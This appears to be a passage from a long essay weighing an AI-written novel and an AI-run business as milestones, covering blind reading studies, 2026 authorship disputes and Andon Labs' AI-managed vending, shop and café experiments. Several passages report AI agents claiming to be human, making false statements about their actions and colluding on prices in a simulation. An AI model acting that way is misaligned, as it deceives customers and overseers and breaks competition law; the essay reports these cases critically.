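The next attempt might therefore be that "five people who have served on major literary juries read the book, and at least three call it as good as a typical Pulitzer finalist". This doesn't require the prize organisers, but the result now depends on who picks the five. Marcus and Brundage would each have reason to veto the other's candidates. *Hurtling through 2026* reviews a prediction that avoided this problem, which was that AI would make a text adventure game the forecaster personally considered as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*. That is easy to settle, but the result would mean little to anyone with different taste.

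A larger panel would reduce the influence of any one reader. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular survey of AI experts called LEAP, has asked its panel questions that depend on what the members will later say. In one, the average expert expected 23 per cent of the panel to say in 2030 that AI had come closest to a "rapid" scenario. According to a discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, its report first presented this figure as the probability of the scenario, and the institute changed the wording after readers complained. A panel vote on a novel would invite the same confusion, since approval by 60 per cent of the jurors doesn't mean there is a 60 per cent chance that the book is good.

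Jurors who know that a machine wrote the book may mark it down or be too easily impressed, so they should read it alongside human books without knowing which is which. But people who serve on literary juries will recognise recent Pulitzer finalists. The organisers could instead commission unpublished manuscripts from former finalists, but this would be expensive, and nobody would know whether those manuscripts were of Pulitzer calibre.

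The organisers also need to know that the machine wrote its book. Kasparov suspected that a grandmaster was behind Deep Blue's play, and a sceptic could likewise suspect a ghostwriter. An independent auditor would have to watch the system run and keep its complete logs, which an AI company might not want to hand over. Outside such a trial, an author is more likely to pass off a machine's work as their own than the reverse. Literary prizes had disputes of that kind in 2026. If such a book won and nobody found out, the milestone would go unrecorded.

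**Human editing.** "Little or no human involvement" needs a limit, and the wager's cost rule makes it harder to set. Ten person-weeks is about 400 hours, which is enough time to set up a system but also to rewrite much of a novel. A rule against people changing more than 1 per cent of the words would still allow an editor to tell the machine to drop a subplot and begin with the funeral, which could greatly improve the book.

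A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten had the same difficulty with a forecasting question about an "AI created song". The phrase might cover a song that people wrote and a machine sang, or one that people built from machine-made loops. The reader's estimate ranged from about 80 per cent to 5 per cent, depending on the criteria.

Human selection is even harder to rule out. Suppose a system writes a Pulitzer-calibre novel once in every thousand attempts. If it writes a thousand novels, the chance that at least one is good enough is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 per cent. Someone with excellent taste could then find that novel and submit it unaltered, and would arguably deserve most of the credit. To prevent this, the criteria could let the machine choose what to submit and count only the first book it delivers. Since the wager is about "books", they should also require it to succeed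 several times, in non-fiction as well as fiction. Most human winners had an editor, so few of them would meet these criteria.

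## A novel written by a machine

Blind juries for whole novels would be slow and expensive, but researchers have run blind comparisons of passages a page or two long. In a 2025 experiment, even trained writers preferred a machine's passages to those of their peers once researchers had trained the machine on the complete works of the author it was imitating.

### Blind tests on short passages

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, gave the same task to three AI models and 28 writers from leading American graduate creative writing programmes (MFAs). The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of a famous author, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Margaret Atwood, following a description of what happens in a real passage by that author. Writers and models received the same 20 sample extracts and the same notes on the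 author's style. The writers earned $75 a passage and had no time limit.

Judges then saw a human passage and a machine passage side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose the better written one. In separate trials they also saw the author's original and chose the passage that came closer to its style. The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers.

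At first the models worked from the instructions alone. The researchers then fine-tuned one of them, GPT-4o, by training it further on the complete works of one author at a time. They did this for 30 living authors, leaving out the passages that the human writers were imitating. The table shows how often readers chose the machine's writing, with the study's odds ratios in brackets.

| Readers and question | Instructions alone | After fine-tuning |
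|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| Trained writers, style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| General readers, quality | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |
| General readers, style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |

An odds ratio of 1 means readers had no preference, and a higher ratio means they favoured the machine's passage. The ratio divides the odds of readers choosing the machine's passage by the odds of their choosing the human's. Because every vote for one is a vote against the other, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds of choosing the machine's. A ratio of 8.16 therefore means that readers chose the machine's passage about 2.9 times as often as the human's, not eight times as often. Chakrabarty and colleagues give the percentages for fine-tuning, and those for instructions alone can be calculated from the odds ratios in the same way.

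The trained writers' preference on quality after fine-tuning was narrow, with a margin of error from about 52 to 63 per cent. General readers had a clearer preference but hardly agreed with one another about which passages were better. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a blind quiz in The New York Times, in which 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI text.

The human writers were strong, and several have since won fellowships or book contracts, but they don't have the stature of Rushdie or Atwood. Readers never had to choose between the machine's writing and Atwood's own. The human writers were also imitating someone else's voice, a task in which training on an author's complete works ought to help a machine a great deal.

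Porter and Machery had reported a similar result for poetry in 2024. Readers couldn't tell AI-generated poems from human ones and rated the AI poems more favourably, even when the human poet was Shakespeare. Literary experts in other studies consistently preferred human work. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno tried to explain the disagreement in *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) by pooling five datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, coherence and swings of emotion, and trained a separate statistical model to predict each reader's choices. Most lay readers judged by readability and richness of language, while most experts gave more weight to the development of themes, variety of rhetoric and how emotion rises and falls over a story.

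That explanation is plausible, but part of the disagreement may come from the quality of the human writers, because the two groups mostly read different things. The experts compared AI with the novelist Patricio Pron or with stories from The New Yorker, while one group of lay readers compared it with average writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues had both groups judge the same passages, and the groups still disagreed sharply when the AI worked from instructions alone.

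The trained writers came to like the machine's prose after fine-tuning, apparently because it removed the habits that make prose recognizable as machine-written. Before fine-tuning, the more machine-like a passage was according to detection software, the less these writers liked it, and clichés accounted for part of the effect. General readers, the people a singularity moment has to persuade, were much less bothered, and they slightly preferred the quality of the machine's writing even before fine-tuning.

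### From a page to a book

A passage of 450 words is less than half of one per cent of a 100,000-word novel. It can show whether a writer has a voice, but a novelist must also set up things in chapter two that matter in chapter twenty, let characters change at a believable pace and find an ending. Also, if a model contradicted itself in one passage out of a hundred, a study of single passages would probably miss it, but a novel would contain about two such contradictions.

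Chakrabarty and colleagues kept to short passages partly because they thought the models of the time couldn't keep a plot and theme coherent over thousands of words. They expected that models would eventually be able to. A person can already build a novel from shorter pieces by steering the model and editing its output, which again makes it hard to decide who deserves the credit.

Researchers generated whole books in 2026, but hardly anyone read them through. The books in *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) averaged 49,000 words, and the human judges read five passages from each. The judges agreed with one another only a little better than chance, which the researchers put down to personal taste and the length of the texts. The ratings were mainly a check that the text was reasonable, since the project was about detecting and attributing machine-written books. *MultiGhostBench* (2026) extended the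 work to several languages and again relied on five passages, with two volunteers per book. Neither study can show how a machine's novel compares with a good human one.

For *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026), researchers generated 8,000 four-chapter stories, averaging 6,500 to 9,400 words depending on the model. Even this length was too much for some models, which kept breaking off, repeating themselves or switching to another language and had to be dropped.

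The best evidence about sustained reading comes from translation. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) reports an experiment in which 15 keen readers each read 8,000-word extracts from novels, about 30 pages, in both a professional's translation and an AI system's. They preferred the human translations overall, though they struggled to identify the AI ones. The AI translations also varied much more in quality within a single book. A machine writing its own novel would have more chances to go wrong, because it would also have to supply the plot and characters. But the group of readers was small, and fidelity to the original also matters in translation.

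### The disputes of 2026

In 2026 publishers and prize juries argued over works that a machine may have written. In the spring Hachette withdrew *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, from sale in Britain and cancelled the American edition. The Week's *Shy Girl and the 'uncertain new era' of AI books* quotes The New York Times as saying that it appeared to be the first commercial novel that a major publisher had pulled over evidence of AI use. The founder of Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, had estimated that AI wrote 78 per cent of the book. Ballard denies using AI and says that an acquaintance she hired to edit the manuscript may have used it without her knowledge.

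Even if a machine did write most of *Shy Girl*, readers did not consider the book a masterpiece. It had an average rating of 3.5 stars on the website Goodreads and sold just under 1,900 print copies in Britain (Rowe, 2026, *'Femgore' horror novel pulled from shelves*).

The next dispute was about the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which had drawn 7,806 entries. On 12 May the magazine Granta published the five regional winners. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a Trinidadian writer whose language the judges called "sublime", according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*. Nabeel Qureshi, who reads a great deal of AI prose in his work, came across the story by chance and was certain within a few sentences that GPT had written it. In the New Statesman he listed the signs, including repeated "not X but Y" constructions and similes that stop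 making sense on reflection, such as "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink". Ethan Mollick, a business professor who studies AI, ran the story through the AI detector Pangram, which rated it 100 per cent AI-generated.

Nazir denies the accusation. The Indian Express' *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’* (2026) reports his explanation that a chronic health condition makes it hard for him to work at a desk, so he dictates almost everything to his phone and edits it lightly. Pangram also flagged two other regional winners, one wholly and one in part. Granta's publisher asked the chatbot Claude about Nazir's story, and it answered that a human had almost certainly not produced it unaided, but critics pointed out that a chatbot is the wrong tool for that question.

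The Commonwealth Foundation, which awards the prize, investigated for about a month, interviewing all five writers and reviewing their drafts, notes and time-stamped files, according to The Indian Express' *Commonwealth Foundation backs winners of 2026 short story prize after AI review* (2026). In late June it said it was satisfied that AI had not written the stories, and about a week later it named Nazir the overall winner. By then Granta had ended its 14-year partnership with the prize. The chair of the judges, the novelist Louise Doughty, still called Nazir's story original, poetic and deeply moving after the review, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). The Foundation has since postponed opening the 2027 competition until January to revise the rules, The Indian Express' *AI scandal fallout* (2026) reports.

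The largest dispute concerned a whole novel that critics had loved. *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die"), by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, is about a teacher's flight from Port-au-Prince to Montreal. The Quebec house Boréal published it in March, and Grasset published it in Paris in August. French critics called it a "prodigious" debut and said its language took their breath away, according to the reviews collected in *L’affaire Thélyson Orélien montre une chaîne du livre en crise* (Crouzet, 2026). Before the French edition appeared, one amateur reviewer wrote that the chapter endings read like bad LinkedIn posts by ChatGPT, and he received private messages calling his accusations defamatory.

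On 21 September the novel won the Fnac prize, whose jury consists of 400 booksellers and 400 readers. Within hours a social media account posted Pangram results suggesting that AI had generated much of the text. Four days after the prize, the novel was off the list for the Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary award. Entrevue's *Sans surprise, l’éditeur de Thélyson Orélien confirme l’utilisation de l’IA* reports that Orélien admitted to plagiarism in older articles and poems, and to using some tools for research, but insisted that no sentence of the novel came from a machine.

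Boréal defended Orélien until mid-October. On 21 October it broke with him, announcing that an outside analysis of the working files had found traces of AI tags in the metadata of some documents. Bouhadjera (2026) notes in *IA et Thélyson Orélien* that Boréal named neither the tags nor the software that left them. Clubic's *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score* (2026) points out that such a trace can't show whether someone used AI to correct a sentence, look something up or write a chapter. In a statement quoted in PressAfrik's *Les Éditions du Boréal rompent leurs liens avec Thélyson Orélien*, Boréal conceded that it doesn't know how far AI contributed and will probably never have a definitive answer. Lequette (2026) reports in *IA : “Je vois dans cette asymétrie une forme de patriarcat sans patriarche”* that Orélien still contested the finding at the end of November.

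The public evidence is consistent with AI having written most of this novel, with Orélien having written it and used AI only to look up foreign expressions, and with many possibilities in between. If AI wrote most of it, a jury of 800 booksellers and readers and much of the French press preferred a machine's work to that season's competing novels by humans, and no laboratory arranged the comparison.

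### What detectors and drafts can prove

All three accusations either began with Pangram's results or soon came to rely mainly on them. According to The Week, the program's claimed accuracy is 99 per cent, but a single figure doesn't show how often it misses a machine's text and how often it wrongly flags a person's. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured both errors on their own passages. Pangram caught 97 per cent of the texts that models wrote from instructions alone and flagged none of the 150 human ones. A rival program, GPTZero, caught 91 per cent, and they judged it more likely to flag human writing.

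No errors in 150 is a good record, though a program with a true error rate of 2 per cent would make none about one time in twenty. How much a small error rate matters depends on how common cheating is. Suppose a detector catches 97 per cent of machine-written stories and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones. If a tenth of all entries come from machines, about 92 per cent of the flagged stories are machine-written. If only a hundredth do, about half of the flagged writers are innocent. In a competition the size of the Commonwealth prize, more than 70 people could be wrongly flagged.

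Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, objects that detectors are unreliable and biased against people who write non-standard English. The objection is serious because the accused writers come from Trinidad, Malta and India. The 150 human passages can't be used to test this, because their writers all lived in the United States and were imitating published authors. The prize's earlier winners allow a partial check. Pangram has analysed the winning stories back to 2012, and accounts differ on whether it flagged any from 2025, but none mentions a flag on an older story. About 50 of the winning stories, from across the Commonwealth, predate ChatGPT. If Pangram flagged none of those, its error rate on similar writing is probably below about 6 per cent, so a very strong bias looks unlikely. However, the stories have been online for years, and Pangram may have been trained on some of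 them.

Detectors also disagree. 24matins' *Prix Fnac 2026* (2026) reports that different programs gave clearly contradictory results for Orélien's novel. They all have trouble with fine-tuned models. In the 2025 experiment, Pangram flagged only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned passages and GPTZero flagged none, although trained writers liked these passages best. Fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author. Detectors may have improved since, but the scandals of 2026 are probably a skewed sample, with many careless users and wrongly accused writers but few skilful users.

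Drafts are the obvious alternative, and the Foundation cleared Nazir because of them. They did less to help Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, whose unpublished novel *Wild Horse Country* came under suspicion in November. In a letter reprinted by Schmidt, a publishing commentator, her agent says that O'Connor Mertens showed her eleven drafts and a notebook of plans, but that a significant question mark now hung over the book. O'Connor Mertens says she wrote it herself, and The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026) reports that she offers her drafts and handwritten notes as proof. The Caine Prize for African Writing reviewed its winner after an article raised the suspicion of AI use, and announced on its *Press* page on 11 November that the award would stand.

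Publishers and juries disagree about how much drafts prove about who wrote a novel. A chatbot can produce early drafts as easily as a final one, so they would need dates that the author couldn't have altered.

### Announced or unannounced

IBM wanted the world to know that Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov, but nobody in the disputes of 2026 wanted a machine to get the credit. The writers denied using AI to write, the Commonwealth Foundation defended its choice, and Hachette and Boréal backed away from the books. This reluctance is the main difficulty with a novel as a singularity moment. Competitions such as the Commonwealth prize require entrants to confirm that they wrote without AI, so a machine's book can win only if someone lies or stays silent. When the truth comes out, the public hears a story about cheating, and the jury is embarrassed to have judged the book good enough to win.

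Authors can also benefit from hiding their use of AI. *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (Entangled Text, 2026), citing an interview in the Guardian, reports that Coral Hart advises authors not to disclose it. Hart says she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025 under 21 pen names. The article also reports that the German publisher Rowohlt has cancelled its edition of Orélien's novel because of undisclosed AI use.

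An author can instead disclose the machine's part from the start, and in October three French entrepreneurs created a prize for those who do. The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* reports that the Prix Pascal is open to unpublished works in French that a person has written with an AI system. Blick's *Le Prix Pascal, premier concours de littérature par IA, est lancé* reports that entries had to be about 300,000 characters long, roughly 50,000 words, and include a technical file naming the tool and the prompts. The jury, led by the essayist Jacques Attali, reads the entries without the authors' names. Entries closed on 30 November, and the organisers plan to announce the winner on 15 December.

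The technical files could show unusually clearly how human and machine divided the work, but the prize has no human-only entries, so its winner will have beaten only other AI-assisted books. The rules also favour texts that help with an ecological, social or ethical problem facing humanity, so a book may win as much for its message as for its prose. That clause came from Attali, according to Antena 3's *În Franţa, se premiază, mai nou și lucrările literare*.

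Readers who know that a book came from a machine may also judge it differently. Chakrabarty and colleagues call the effect of such a label an open question, because all their comparisons were blind. An earlier experiment varied what 68 business students knew about who had written some film synopses. According to Marco and colleagues, who reuse its data, the students rated a small AI model above average human writers, which is a much lower standard than a prize-winning novel.

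To isolate the effect of the label, researchers would have to give the same passage to randomly chosen groups of readers and tell some that a person wrote it and others that a machine did. Any difference in the ratings would then come from the label. The researchers should also mislabel human passages, because readers may mark down anything they believe a machine wrote.

The Orélien affair resembles such an experiment because the novel's reputation collapsed while, as Crouzet stresses, the text stayed the same. But much else changed in those weeks. Readers learned of the plagiarism, and Boréal said that its fundamental concern was trust between author and publisher. Some of the early praise may also have been hype, which Crouzet thinks began when foreign publishers bid for the rights. The Nazir case is just as hard to interpret. Doughty believes that Nazir wrote the story and finds it moving,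 while Qureshi believes that a machine wrote it and finds it not particularly good. Qureshi may think less of the prose because he believes a machine wrote it, or the prose may have led him to believe that.

Labelling a novel as machine-written doesn't necessarily ruin its sales. In *Tout ça pour ça!*, Morales (2026) complains that shops were still selling Orélien's novel by the pallet in November. Chakrabarty and colleagues say a low price could tempt readers to buy a novel they know a machine wrote. Strong sales would show that people were willing to read such a novel, but not that it surpassed human novels.

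### Whether the author's life is part of the book

Many writers and critics think a machine couldn't surpass a novelist even in a fair test. An editorial in The Indian Express (2026) argues that literature is more than well-made sentences because it includes the work of finding words for one's own experience. An article in Prospect says the value of creative writing lies in the connection between people. The Korea Times' *UK writer M. John Harrison wins Booker for AI-tinged apocalyptic novel* reports that some judges of the 2026 Booker Prize said they wanted a shortlist of distinctly human books that AI could not replicate. A jury that applied this standard every year would have to change its requirements whenever the models improved, much as the AI effect would predict.

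The simplest reply is that readers in blind tests judge only the words, and on short passages they often prefer the machine's. Morales, who deplores this argument, says some of France's leading writers made it during the Orélien affair, when they held that only the result counts. In *L’artiste face au vertige de la page pleine*, Darmon (2026) is convinced that AI wrote much of Orélien's novel but still sees a good deal of the author in it, because he thinks art now lies more in the intention and the choice of direction than in the execution. On his view, the machine deserves less of the credit, however good the prose.

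Blind tests bear on the appeal to experience only if it is a prediction that a system which has never lived will write worse books. Qureshi makes this prediction, and he also argues that AI improves fastest where a program can check its own answers, as in chess or mathematics, whereas no program can reliably recognise a masterpiece. Training also pulls a model towards likely sentences, while great books are surprising. He expects competent thrillers and romances long before an AI *Ulysses*, and says that literature has not yet had its "Deep Blue" moment. The fine-tuning results are weak evidence against him, because one round of training on a single author removed much of what experts disliked. But those results concern imitations of existing authors, and his claim is about books that nobody could have predicted.

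The appeal may also mean that a novel is worth more because someone lived through what it describes. Critics received *C'était ça ou mourir* partly as testimony that gave migrants back a human face. If it was not based on any migrant's experience, those critics were wrong about something important, even if every sentence was as good as they said. A blind test can't refute this view, because it hides whether anyone lived through the events. Readers who hold it could find a machine's novel better written than any on the Booker shortlist and still not accept that the machine had surpassed human novelists.

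## A company managed by AI

If a machine ran a business and earned more than good human managers would have earned, most people could understand the result and an auditor could confirm it, whereas the merit of a novel is a matter of taste. No machine has done this yet. Since 2025, AI systems have managed a vending business, a shop and a café while people did the physical work and dealt with the worst mistakes. The vending business eventually got through most weeks without losing money, but the shop and the café were still losing money in the summer of 2026.

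### Titles, advice and decisions

Headlines about AI bosses cover three arrangements. In one, a company merely gives a program a title. In August 2022 NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese maker of online games, announced that a virtual executive named Tang Yu would be rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. The human directors stayed in place, and outsiders had no way to tell which decisions, if any, came from the program.

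More often, AI prepares options and a human chief executive chooses between them, which is decision support. International Holding Company, a conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, went a little further in 2024 and made an AI system a non-voting observer on its board. If such a company does well, it is hard to divide the credit between the AI and the executives, who may have followed its advice, ignored it, or asked for it after making up their minds.

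A program can also make the decisions itself, choosing what to sell, what to charge and whom to hire, while people carry out its instructions. Only this arrangement could show that a machine manages better than people do, and reports tend to exaggerate how fully anyone has tried it. Andon Market is a San Francisco gift shop managed by an AI agent called Luna, but a start-up called Andon Labs holds the lease and employs the staff. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (2026) is about this shop. The shop's website called it "San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique" and attributed a motto to "Luna, Owner". Luna told Sherwood News that it owned and operated the shop and that "de facto CEO" was a good way to put it.

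### Project Vend

Andon Labs tests how AI systems behave when they have real responsibilities. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office with a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments. An agent nicknamed Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran the shop. It decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder, and it dealt with customers over Slack. It also kept notes, because the full history of the business was too long for the model to process at once. People from Andon Labs restocked the shop and acted as its wholesaler without telling Claudius.

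Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business. Claudius was good at finding suppliers, but it lost money. Its steepest loss came when it bought a large batch of metal cubes and sold them below cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. One employee asked why it offered a 25 per cent staff discount when almost all its customers were staff. Claudius agreed with the objection and announced the end of discount codes, but was offering them again within days. At the end of March it began to claim that it was a person, and promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering goods.

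Most of these mistakes could have been avoided with little business knowledge. Anthropic suspected that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it too eager to please customers, and expected better tools and models to fix many of the faults. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) called the agents the company was running that summer "clearly not ready" to manage businesses by themselves, since none had made a meaningful profit even though company staff regularly intervened.

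Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and check prices and delivery times in a web browser. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and branches in New York and London. As the phase went on, loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

Claudius also got a boss, an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash, which set its targets and had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. One of its motivational messages reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the gap as $12,287.25, which was $63.55 too low. On some nights the two agents had long exchanges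 about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the business may have started to make money in spite of Cash, and notes that the two agents shared many blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model.

It is hard to say what reversed the losses. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same months, and it believes that one of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The customers had changed too, because Anthropic's staff were getting tired of haggling. Claudius was also never fully independent, since it had to go to a person before paying for anything.

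People also had to step in when Claudius made bad decisions. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee persuaded it that a colleague named Mihir had been elected chief executive. A human manager who made these mistakes would soon lose the job, but few shopkeepers have customers who spend months trying to trick them.

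### Simulated businesses

A real fridge can't be rerun with a different manager, so Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business that different models can run under the same conditions. In the original version, from early 2025, the best model started with $500 and finished with an average of about $2,200. The one person who tried it finished with $844. However, one amateur's single attempt doesn't show how well people can manage such a business, and every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery date or forgot an order and never recovered.

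The successor, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. According to Epoch AI, which tracks the results, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000. That figure is a calculation based on earning about $206 a day for 302 days, not the result of a person running the simulation.

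So the two versions set very different human standards, and a model could easily beat $844 and still fall far short of $63,000. A fair comparison would need experienced shopkeepers to play the same simulated year, with the same information and a reason to try hard.

The newest result comes from a variant in which several models compete. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. That is about 18 per cent of the estimate for a strong human strategy, though vending machines that share customers can't all earn what one could on its own. The models could email one another under pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate prices once they learned they would be competing on the same busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.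 Agreements between competitors to fix prices are illegal in the United States, so a ranking by profit alone could put a company that broke the law first.

In 2024, researchers at the University of Cambridge tested GPT-4o, a model now long superseded, against students and bank executives in a simulation of the car industry. GPT-4o did better than the people on most measures, including profit, but the simulated board dismissed it sooner than the best students. Its strategy relied too heavily on familiar conditions, so it handled sudden shocks badly. A real chief executive might face such a shock once in ten years, and a short trial would probably not include one.

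### A shop and a café

In March 2026 Andon Labs leased premises in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco, for three years at $7,500 a month. It gave an AI called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to open a shop and make a profit. Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) reports that Luna took five minutes to put up profiles on recruitment sites. About a hundred people applied, and Luna interviewed 20 of them by video call, doing most of the talking. It didn't always mention that it was an AI, though it told one applicant who asked why its camera was off that it had no face.

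Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders of Andon Labs, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, want to find out what Luna can't handle and use that to improve tests of AI systems, and that they have no plans for a chain of shops. The shop is therefore a poor guide to how much profit an AI manager could make with an owner who cared only about money.

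The shop opened at the start of April. In The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a visitor from The New York Times found empty front windows, no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) also mentions the candles and describes Luna as effectively the chief executive. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, says that Luna made false statements about its actions and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. An AI system wrote that summary, so it deserves some caution.

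In August the shop was in the news around the world because its AI, Luna, had fired someone. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months before but lost track of it, and kept issuing warnings and arranging extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. Andon Labs could have stopped the dismissal if it had been illegal or unethical, according to Dagens PS's *Kom för sent till jobbet*.

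That episode and bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* together show who did what.

| Matter | Luna | People at Andon Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Found painters online, instructed them by phone and paid them | Signed the lease and obtained permits |
| Goods | Chose the stock and set the prices | Pointed out mistakes, such as a logo the size of a pea |
| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed and chose | Became the legal employer and guaranteed the pay |
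| Shifts | Set the rota, with too few staff at busy weekends | Discussed the rota with Luna, which then changed it |
| Dismissal | Recommended it, after a prompt | Reviewed the recommendation and carried it out |

Luna clearly did much of a manager's work, but the table doesn't support the premise of "no human decision-makers" that Fortune (2026) attributes to these businesses. Petersson's company decided when Luna's forgetfulness had gone on long enough, which is the kind of decision a chief executive makes about a shop manager.

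Luna did not meet its one financial goal. In April it forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The shop lost about $13,000 early on. Luna calculated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, with about half of that going to rent. The shop still had not made a profit by mid-August, and t3n's *KI-Agentin als Chefin* (2026) reported in September that it was losing money but its staff were content. These losses don't prove that Luna is a worse manager than a person, because new shops often lose money in their first months and no human manager was given $100,000 and similar premises nearby for comparison.

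Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April, managed by an agent called Mona that ran on Google's Gemini. Within weeks, two articles gave very different impressions of how it was doing. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports revenue of over $4,000 in 14 days. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, says that Mona was driving the café out of business, having spent over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget and sold $5,700 worth of goods. Both could be true, because the revenue figure leaves out costs and the spending figure includes setting up the café. Mona's early tasks included a $13,000 deposit, and if that came out of the same budget, most of the money spent may not have been lost.

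ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* later reported that Mona spent about $38,000 against revenue of $9,000 before Andon Labs switched it to GPT-5.5, which began ordering less. Mona's earlier orders had included 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff and 120 eggs for a café without a stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts that when the baristas objected to the eggs, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. An Andon Labs staff member blamed the model's limited memory, since Mona lost access to old orders once they dropped out of the text it could process. An employee told the Swedish press that Mona would have struggled without someone on site to fix problems.

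If one of these businesses turns a profit, it will be hard to tell whether good management or free publicity was the cause. Some customers surely came because an AI was in charge. Andon Market's website advertised its appearance on the front page of The New York Times, and a start-up paid Mona $317 to name a pastry after it for three months. Andon Labs could test the effect of publicity by opening another shop without revealing who manages it, though the staff and suppliers would also have to keep the secret.

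### The million-dollar test

Luna's starting budget happens to match the one in a well-known proposal. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested replacing the Turing test with a practical task: an AI would have to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. It would have to study the market, design a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate and advertise. Suleyman wanted to measure what a system can get done, whether or not it seems human or understands anything.

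The test has strengths as a public marker, since everyone understands a million dollars, bank records are hard to fake, and an online business needs less manual labor than a café. The wording should be clearer, however, because "make $1 million" could mean sales, and a business can sell $1 million of goods at a loss. The rules would also have to exclude fraud, price-fixing and famous sponsors.

Luck is harder to rule out. Suppose a program with no business sense places $100,000 on a fair bet that pays ten times the stake. It has a one in ten chance of finishing with $1 million, the best chance any series of fair bets can offer without borrowing. If ten developers each let a program try this, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 per cent, and the public would hear only about the winner. An online shop that spends its whole budget on one fashionable product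 is taking much the same gamble. If the same system had to succeed three times in a row, a pure gambler's chance would fall to one in a thousand.

Repeated success would show that a machine can do something profitable that very few people can do on demand. That might well impress the public more than a good year at a large company run by an AI. But it would not show that the machine could run a large company, because the test has no board, trade union or factory to close, and a few months is too short for most strategic mistakes to become apparent.

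In late 2025, Sam Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive, and that an AI would clearly do his job much better than he does someday. OpenAI sells AI, so it would have a commercial reason to make such an appointment before the system was ready. The announcement would also prove little unless OpenAI disclosed how often people overruled the new chief executive, since the appointment might otherwise resemble Tang Yu's.

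### How much a chief executive matters

If OpenAI or another large company did hand control to an AI and profits rose the following year, the AI might deserve the credit, but the rise might also have come from a growing market, a rival's setbacks, or a product from the previous management that had started to sell. Some press reports about Tang Yu noted that NetDragon's shares beat Hong Kong's main index after the appointment, but roughly half of all companies would beat the index after any new hire.

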